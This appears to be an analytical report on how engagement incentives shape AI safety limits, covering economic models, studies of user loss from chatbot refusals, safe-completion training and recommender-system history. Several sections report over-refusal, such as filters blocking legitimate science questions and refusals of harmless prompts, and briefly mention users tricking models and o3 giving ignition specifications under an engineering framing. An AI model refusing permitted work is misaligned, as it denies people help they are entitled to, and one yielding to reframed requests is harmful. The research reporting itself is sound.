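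A lender can check its rule by approving a few loans it would normally reject and seeing whether they are repaid, but a chatbot company can't responsibly test its limits by answering a random sample of requests about nerve agents. A lender also always knows when a borrower stops paying, whereas the harm from a dangerous answer usually happens where the company can't see it. The company therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as experts' judgments of what an answer would have allowed someone to do.

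Another gap is that Meta's measure of depth, the average activity among users who were active at all, can rise when unhappy people quit. Suppose eight users send 20 messages each and two send 5, for an average of 17. If those two leave because the product upset them, the average rises to 20 although nobody is using the product more. Meta also counts active users, so it would detect the loss, but only if the two left before the test ended.

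### A market that rewards safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about competition. It considers a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots, build products on it. If an agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency wants a safer language model.

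The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates its fee with the provider, decides how much to add to the provider's safety training, and chooses how much to sell. Investment means collecting examples for safety training. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the provider's fee, is

c + b/E^β, where E = f + p^ρ.

Here c is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents that more training could prevent. The firm's own safety examples are f, and the provider's are p. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, makes the provider's examples less useful than the firm's, since they are less specific to the firm's business. With a higher β, accidents fall faster as examples accumulate.

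Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can gain by taking customers from its rivals, but this only moves customers around within the industry. For example, by Tsoy's formulas with β = 1, five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical) each aim for about 53% more safety data than would maximize their joint profit.

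More competitors don't always make products safer. If the number of firms in this example rises from two to five, each firm's own target falls by about 17%, because a firm that sells less gains less from cutting its accident costs. The level that would maximize joint profit falls even more, so five firms exceed it by more than two firms would. With many firms, total investment can rise again because the provider's examples help all of them.

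The provider may still invest too little. It negotiates with each firm separately and receives only part of what its safety work is worth to them. The firms would jointly pay for more, but no single negotiation achieves this. Suppose the provider charges a subscription and captures half the gain, ρ is 0.5, and the firms would add some examples of their own either way. It then collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. It invests even less if it charges by the token. This underinvestment matters for safety limits because the provider trains the model to refuse requests and decides whether to release it.

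The kind of competition matters too. In a different supply-chain model, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that stronger price competition leads downstream firms to use less data when adapting a model to their needs. If safety examples are among the data they cut, this competition would make their products less safe.

Tsoy also compares ways for a government to increase safety investment:

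- A minimum safety level for finished products has no effect if firms already exceed it. A higher minimum makes them invest more, and the provider never invests less as a result.
- An audit that sets a minimum for the provider's model may lead firms to cut their own safety work, but the total does not fall.
- Higher fines for accidents increase investment and reduce profits.
- Subsidies increase both investment and profits but cost public money. A subsidy to the provider could also make up for what its customers fail to pay it.

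Very strict minimums may lead firms to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability for the provider can increase or reduce safety, since it makes accidents more expensive but also makes the business less profitable. These results assume perfect enforcement. They differ from those of an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, in which weak regulation could make products less safe.

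### Why the two models disagree

The main difference is how much safety reduces usefulness. Tsoy assumes that extra safety data never make a product less useful, because they only help a firm reach a balance it has already chosen. In the strictness model this would mean a = 0, and the company would choose the strictest limits. The assumption is reasonable for a travel chatbot that invents refund rules, since no customer wants it to, but not for a companion app that bars teenagers from romantic role-play, since many of them want it.

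The models also differ in who bears the harm. In Tsoy's main model, accidents cost the firms that sell the product, so the market puts a price on them. The model's measure of economic welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, although an extension adds it. Tsoy's finding that firms invest "more" than the level that maximizes industry profit therefore doesn't mean that they invest enough to protect everyone else. A company could spend heavily to stop its chatbot from embarrassing business customers while loosening a limit that protected strangers.

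Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The strictness model could include a catastrophe as a very large H, but λ would then have to shrink, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Insurance may not cover the rest. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Users also can't discipline a company by leaving after a disaster.

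The firms in Tsoy's model do not learn from use. If they did, they would probably invest more in safety, because fewer accidents lower their costs, lower costs increase sales, and they would also learn from each sale. In the strictness model, learning instead gives a company reason to loosen its limits when they mostly drive users away. Learning makes each use more valuable, so it strengthens the incentive to make whichever safety choice increases use. Its effect on a particular limit depends on how many users the limit turns away and how many would have left without it.

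## How many users does a refusal cost?

The pressure to loosen a limit depends partly on how much the limit reduces use. For refusals, the most careful estimate comes from logs of old conversations. In about half of the cases with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that a person would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the rest, it made no measurable difference.

### A natural experiment in old chat logs

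A company can't easily use an A/B test to measure how many users it loses to refusals, because one group would receive the answers that the limit exists to withhold. A business that uses a model through an API can't run the test at all, because it has no control over what the model refuses. It could switch to a less strict model, but quality, speed and price would change too.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW* ("refusal aversion in the wild"), got around this by using the randomness in chatbots' replies. A chatbot picks each word partly at random from the likely next words, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one day and an answer the next. In one log, ten conversations opened with an identical request for an episode where one character hypnotizes another, in a series based on the film *Encanto*. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and wrote the episode once. Because the requests were identical, it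 was largely chance which conversation got the episode, so comparing what people did next is much like running an experiment.

The conversations come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains chats from a demonstration site where people tried out many models in 2023, and WildChat contains chats from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models from 2023 to mid-2025. Kireyev used about 354,000 English conversations with 15 models. A language model labeled each first reply as a refusal or not, and Kireyev measured whether the user then sent another message. The analysis covers only prompts that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, because most refusals occur on those prompts.

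Few prompts repeat word for word, so Kireyev also adjusted for differences between prompts. For each one, a statistical model estimates e, the probability that the chatbot refuses it, and m, the probability that the user continues if the chatbot answers. With Y equal to 1 if the user continued and 0 if not, and R the number of refused conversations, the effect of a refusal is

effect = (1/R) × [Σ (Y − m) over refused conversations − Σ (e/(1 − e)) × (Y − m) over answered ones].

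The first sum compares what people did after a refusal with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second corrects errors in that prediction, giving most weight to answered prompts that the chatbot was likely to refuse. For one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, m was 0.29 and the user left, so it contributed −0.29. The user who got the episode also left, and m was 0.37 for that conversation, so it contributed about +0.37 and made the estimated loss smaller.

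The adjustment changes the result a lot for some models. People who got a refusal from Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than people who got an answer. After adjustment the gap was 3 points, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply.

### Seven losses and six unclear results

Kireyev treated each model on each set of conversations as a separate case. Of the 19 cases, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. The intervals below show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

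| Model and conversations | Change in share who continue (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
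| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

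Only some of the last six results are evidence that refusals are harmless. The data for GPT-4o mini on risky prompts are consistent with both no loss and a loss of 11 points. The result for GPT-4.1 mini, the newest model in the table, is much more precise and rules out all but a very small loss. That might mean people now mind refusals less, but the result is based on only about a thousand users.

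A refusal lowered the share of GPT-4o users who continued by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts. The size of the drop therefore depends on who is using the model and how many of them would have continued anyway. Kireyev's figures imply that only about 10% of the GPT-4o users in the risky sample would have continued after an answer, so a drop of 2.9 points means losing almost three in ten of them. Across the seven clear losses, a refusal removed between 24% and 51% of the people who would otherwise have continued.

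The positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to come from users trying again. Among those who stayed after a refusal, 41% sent an empty message, which made the model produce another reply, often with the content it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points and was still indistinguishable from zero.

People who continue after a refusal are often not satisfied. Across the 13 cases, in 58% of their non-empty messages they repeated or rephrased the request, and in another 20% they tried to trick or pressure the model into answering. The loss of satisfied users is therefore probably larger than the table suggests.

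### How far the estimates reach

The larger losses hold up fairly well. GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate tripled between November 2023 and March 2024, which could have distorted the comparison, but adjusting for the date barely changed the result. When a different model labeled the refusals, all seven losses except Vicuna-13b's remained clear. Some unmeasured feature of the prompts could still affect both the refusal and the user's decision to leave. In six of the 13 cases, such a feature would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, while a weaker one could overturn the other seven.

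The estimates may not apply to today's products, because none of the models is newer than April 2025 and many of the users were enthusiasts and testers. The method also works worst for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

The study measures dropping out of a conversation, not leaving the service, and someone who gives up on one question may return an hour later with another. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues, in which a single failure to make progress preceded about 45% of long-term departures. That suggests a few bad exchanges can drive customers away, but most of these failures were probably not safety refusals, and some of the customers might have left anyway.

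### Why a small average can matter

Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of a million conversations, and each refusal lowers the chance that the user continues by 10 points. Then

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2,000

fewer conversations continue. A refusal rate of 2% is realistic: in WildChat's general traffic, refusals made up 1.9% of GPT-4.1 mini's replies and 4.2% of GPT-4o's. If 400,000 of the million conversations would otherwise have continued, the loss is half of one percent.

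A product team can still detect a loss that small. In an A/B test with a million independent conversations in each group, a fall from 40.0% to 39.8% is about three times the standard error (the typical size of chance variation), so the team would probably recognize it as a real effect. The test usually wouldn't show the harm that the refusals prevented.

The average also doesn't show which users get the refusals. If all 20,000 fall on 5% of users, and those users chat as much as everyone else, the chatbot refuses 40% of their conversations. A role-play app might attract mostly users like these. If its model refused one conversation in five, 20,000 fewer conversations per million would continue, ten times the loss in the first example. The app's owner would have a strong reason to move to a provider whose model refuses less.

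### Votes and ratings

People also react badly to refusals when asked to judge replies. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed almost 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, with ties accounting for much of the rest. When a refusal was paired with an ordinary answer, it won only 4% of the time.

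Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live prices, won 16%, so voters seem to mind an ethical objection more than an inability to help.

These votes probably overstate how many people a refusal drives away. Voters see the refusal next to a reply that may have done what they asked, whereas most chatbot users see only one reply and need some effort to get another.

Some users do go elsewhere, which may benefit a strict company's rivals. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from the same site to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same rules, the proprietary models could gain market share. A common rule would therefore reduce what a strict company loses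 by refusing, but make the market more concentrated.

People may prefer a wrong answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants 18 questions each, with replies. Some replies were correct and others were made up, and most groups also saw some refusals. Participants recognized that the made-up answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but they were still more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Training a model on such ratings could teach it to guess rather than refuse.

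Explaining the refusal helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals among the 18 replies, a short explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance.

However, participants' overall ratings of the system did not differ clearly between the groups that saw it refuse often, rarely or never. People can evidently dislike a refusal without thinking much less of the product. The system refused because information was missing or conflicting, not for safety reasons, and Pasch's results suggest that people might have reacted worse to an ethical objection.

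### Correct refusals and over-refusals

A company that wants to reduce these losses needs to know how many come from over-refusal. In the example above, if 70% of the refused requests were harmless and every refusal led to the same number of lost conversations, the company could recover 1,400 of the 2,000 lost conversations without weakening the limit, but not the other 600.

Kireyev's estimates combine the two kinds. Pasch comes closer to separating them by using a moderation tool to check the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. The tool did not flag 70% of them, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The true rate of over-refusal could be lower, because the tool can miss dangerous prompts.

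Refusals won 7% of votes on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. Voters may have accepted refusals more readily when they saw a reason for them. But both models are also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, and then voters compare a refusal with another refusal instead of an answer.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, found something closer to the opposite. They gave 480 participants neutral-sounding questions and asked them to imagine either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. Those imagining a malicious reason reacted worse to a correct refusal than those imagining a harmless reason did to a mistaken one. Participants were playing a part, so this is weak evidence about real criminals or stalkers, but it is a reason to doubt that a company can use complaints to identify which refusals are mistakes.

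A direct measure of over-refusal needs requests known to be harmless. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and also ran the text through OpenAI's moderation tool. Each system refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of the material. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused many passages on subjects politically sensitive in China, which is censorship more than over-caution. The test contained no dangerous requests, so it can't show whether GPT-5 had become more precise or just more compliant.

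### Saying less instead of saying no

The wording of a refusal also affects the size of the loss. In Kireyev's data on the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the loss was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones. Long refusals also did better in Pasch's voting data, perhaps because they more often gave a reason or an alternative.

Zheng and colleagues compared a flat refusal with several softer replies. The best was partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out anything the user could act on. Compared with a full answer, it lowered people's impressions less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Yet the nine models in the study seldom replied this way, and the scoring models that developers use in training often ranked such replies last.

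Partial compliance also has a drawback. In Zheng and colleagues' version, the reply is deliberately vague and includes no notice that information has been withheld. A person with a legitimate need might take it for the best answer available and stop looking.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a more open version of this idea, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Earlier models were trained to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse, which made them easy to fool. For example, o3 gave detailed specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

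Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Then, in reinforcement learning, scoring models rate each reply to a safety-related prompt for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

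A reply can score as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative. Suppose a full but dangerous answer has helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0, general guidance has h = 0.5 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the guidance. If the developer instead added the scores, with the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 that Han and colleagues used at Meta, the dangerous answer would score highest, at 0.70 against 0.65 for the guidance.

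Multiplying the scores doesn't make the limit absolute, though. A very helpful answer that breaks the rules slightly, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7, scores 0.63, higher than the guidance. The protection depends on how much small violations lower the safety score.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and ran them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The second model was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe replies were also more helpful, especially on malicious requests, where they scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

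Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's rules reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 did better than o3 in the same kind of test, but the two differ in many other ways. Of GPT-5's unsafe replies about biological risks, 15% had moderate or high potential harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

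OpenAI loosened its written rule at the same time. Its models used to refuse anything that closely resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Now they may give information that would not materially help someone do harm, such as a broad overview of how car thieves work. The reviewers' ratings are some evidence that this made the limit more precise without weakening it. But OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and the evaluation measured helpfulness rather than whether people kept using the product.

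Newer models still refuse most plainly harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 such prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partly 4% of the time. In most refusals, they declined explicitly and told the user that the request was wrong, though in many they also offered something safer. Users may dislike the moralizing more than the refusal.

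Over-refusal has not steadily declined either. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. Anthropic also reports that its larger model, Fable 5, very rarely over-refuses on prompts about general usage rules, users' wellbeing or bias. But Fable 5's separate filters have blocked many legitimate questions.

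When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in one independent set of tests, mostly on science questions. Another tester found that Fable 5 refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.1 block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but that it has kept a wide safety margin because the newer model is better at hacking.

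Falling back on an older model is less of a loss to the user than a refusal. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the arrangement by arguing that people who reject Fable because it falls back about 5% of the time would have to use the older model all the time. That is a good argument for users who rarely trigger the filters, but a biologist who triggers them with almost every question gets little benefit from the newer model and has more reason to look for a model without filters.

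## What did recommender systems do when safety cost engagement?

Social media companies faced this conflict long before chatbot companies did. Facebook weakened or held back several measures against divisive posts, at least once because they might lower its main engagement metric. YouTube sharply cut its recommendations of conspiracy videos and probably lost little. In long experiments at both companies, some measures that reduced use in the first weeks raised it later. A company that relies on short tests may therefore reject limits whose later gains in use would have made up for the early losses.

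### How a feed ranks posts

A feed has far more posts to choose from than anyone will read, so software ranks them. For each post, a model trained on past behavior estimates the probability that the user will click, like, comment, share or keep watching. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Whatever the user does next becomes training data for later predictions.

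Suppose a feed considers only likes and comments:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment).

The table compares two invented posts when a like has a weight of 1.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score if w₂ = 5 | Score if w₂ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of her dog | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The photo ranks above the insult when a comment has a weight of 5, but below it when the weight is 30. The order switches at a weight of 7.5, although the posts and the user's tastes stay the same.

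A safety limit in a feed is often one more term in this sum. A demotion subtracts points from posts that software has given a label such as "probable misinformation". If the company took 0.5 off the insult's score of 0.95, the photo would return to the top. The insult would stay on the site, but fewer people would see it and the company would lose some comments.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper based on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that the formulas platforms use to rank content often have hundreds of terms. It also gives strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases use. In 2020 experiments, people who got a roughly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months.

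### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook is the best-recorded case because journalists obtained its internal documents. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes two of them. According to a 2016 presentation, the company's own recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. A 2018 slide warned that, without intervention, the algorithms would feed users more and more divisive content to gain their attention and time.

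In January 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with friends. According to internal memos, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017.

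*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook measured success in points. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. In surveys that summer, though, many users said their feeds had become worse. Data scientists at the company concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was making angry voices louder. Publishers and politicians had also noticed which posts spread. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%.

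Facebook staff proposed several fixes, including one called Sparing Sharing, which would have reduced the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favored. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence on the ranking than someone who interacted with 15, and the hyperactive accounts were much more partisan on average. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, worried about the effect on publishers with enthusiastic followings. According to people briefed on the decision, Zuckerberg approved the measure but cut its weight by 80%.

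Another fix reduced a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing the boost for civic and health information also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo on the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

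The memo is one employee's account of a meeting, but it is unusually direct evidence that a safety measure could not lower the engagement metric much. Executives had more mixed reasons for resisting other proposals. Kaplan called some efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", and executives feared accusations of political bias because measures against clickbait affected conservative publishers more. A company that didn't care about engagement might also have rejected some of these proposals.

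According to TIME, employees wrote after a meeting with Zuckerberg that they would give lower priority to plans against "manufactured virality" because of his feedback. He approved several other proposals at the meeting. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that the company had discouraged research on the subject.

Facebook (now Meta) also rejected the general charge. "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety," said Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, in a statement that Fortune (2021) published. Stone pointed out that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any system that optimizes for something, and that the company had a team to deal with this.

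The company went further in August 2021, nearly a year and a half after the meeting with Stepanov, when it announced wider tests of a feed that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Cunningham and colleagues quote a later description of the policy, under which Facebook removed all the weight on those two predictions. That change would lower the insult's score in the two-post example from 0.95 to 0.05. Backstrom said the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

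### What Twitter users said they wanted

A company could defend engagement ranking by arguing that people click on what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this argument on Twitter without the company's help. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

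The table gives the average difference between the ranked and chronological tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the chronological tweets differed from one another.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
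| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. They also liked its tweets slightly better overall, but the algorithm chose political tweets that they said they wanted less.

Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking users what they want may therefore protect them from content that upsets them but do little to reduce attacks on the other side.

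The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit also covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether the feed had a lasting effect on anyone's views. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side after up to three months.

Those experiments also show that a chronological feed is not a safe default. It raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because it removed the quality terms in the company's ranking formula along with the engagement predictions.

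### YouTube's cut in borderline recommendations

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included phony miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat. The change applied to less than 1% of YouTube's videos, and people could still find the affected videos by searching. Outside evaluators rated a sample of videos, and YouTube trained models on their ratings to judge the rest.

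YouTube made more than 30 changes to reduce recommendations of videos that came close to breaking its rules or contained harmful misinformation. By the fall of 2019, Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when YouTube recommended them from channels they did not subscribe to, according to *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*.

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid checked this from outside YouTube in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020). Over 15 months, they collected more than 8 million recommendations that YouTube attached to videos from about a thousand news and information channels, and used software to estimate how many promoted conspiracy theories. The estimated share fell from almost 10% in late 2018 to a low of 3% the following summer.

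When Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations attached to popular videos, the share began to rise again after May 2019, and by early 2020 it was only 40% lower than at the time of the announcement. This doesn't refute YouTube's figure, because YouTube measured viewing time, while the researchers counted recommendations, and only those shown to someone who was not logged in. They also found few recommendations on the three subjects that YouTube had named in public, and suspected that YouTube scrutinized well-publicized theories more closely than others.

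Some of the demand for conspiracy videos seems to have shifted after YouTube demoted them. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found that people shared the demoted videos less on Twitter and Reddit, but that Reddit users shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels in general.

YouTube had less to lose than Facebook from limiting borderline content. Borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched, so YouTube would have lost little even if that viewing had stopped entirely. YouTube also says that many advertisers refuse to appear beside such videos, and that it has seen no evidence that the videos are more engaging than others on average. But Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it.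 YouTube's example therefore shows that a company will keep a limit that barely reduces engagement when legislators and advertisers want it, which is weak evidence about limits that would reduce engagement a lot.

### When a loss turns into a gain

Some limits seem to reduce engagement only because the company stops measuring too soon. In an experiment lasting more than a year, Facebook sent one group of users only the notifications it considered relevant to them. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more time there than the comparison group.

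*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects this and similar cases. When YouTube demoted trashy or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's level by three months. Facebook did the reverse, removing some of its quality terms, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

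One likely reason is that people react to a missing post immediately but take months to decide whether a site is worth their time. Staff from several platforms told Sigerson and colleagues that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. Suppose a limit costs 0.5% of use at once and gradually wins back 1% by keeping people who would have left. If the gain builds up at that speed, the net change after t days is

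−0.5 + (1 − 2^(−t/30)) percent.

After a week the company sees a loss of about 0.35%. After 30 days it breaks even, and eventually it gains 0.5%. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, so the company would probably reject the limit.

Such reversals are rare overall. Netflix looked back at 200 A/B tests and found that a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision made after two months 95% of the time. But two months may be too short to detect an effect that takes a year to appear. The staff at the workshop thought changes to content quality were among the most likely to reverse, and many safety limits in a feed are changes to content quality.

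Fewer notifications don't always lead to more use, either. Pinterest tested a badge, a small alert on the app's icon, that raised the number of daily users by 7% at first. The increase shrank over an experiment of more than a year, but was still 2.5% at the end. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that the company sent significantly fewer notifications a day and that people clicked on a larger share of them. That share would have risen even if Meta had only dropped notifications nobody opened, so the rise doesn't show that people used Instagram more.

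A company can also accept a loss on one metric because it trusts another. In 2012, YouTube began to rank videos by watch time as well as clicks, and views immediately dropped by 20%. YouTube kept the change because it thought finishing a video was better evidence of value than opening one. It later reported that more users kept coming back.

In all of these cases, the people who benefited were the users themselves. As in the strictness model, usage may never recover from a limit that protects someone outside the platform, such as the target of a harassment campaign.

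### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts can make a company pay for harm that its engagement metrics don't measure. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley. By her account, she was hooked on social media from childhood, and her mental health suffered for it. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

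Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on the design of the products, including infinite scroll (a feed that never ends) and autoplay (which starts the next video automatically), according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A feed that stopped after fifty posts would give people a natural moment to leave, so it would probably reduce use.

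Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." YouTube argued that it isn't social media. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* calls the verdict a landmark. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7. YouTube followed on July 13, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

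The next Los Angeles test case ended in settlements. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that Meta settled with an 18-year-old from Mississippi at the end of October, during jury selection. She and a 16-year-old girl still had claims against Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with both on November 2.

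Six million dollars is very little for companies of this size. Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, or about $6 million every 37 minutes. But thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and a thousand awards of the same size would total $6 billion. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case state prosecutors brought over harm to children. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. If the verdicts survive, the companies will bear a larger share of the harm, and the cases may become a model for lawsuits over chatbots.

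### What carries over to chatbots

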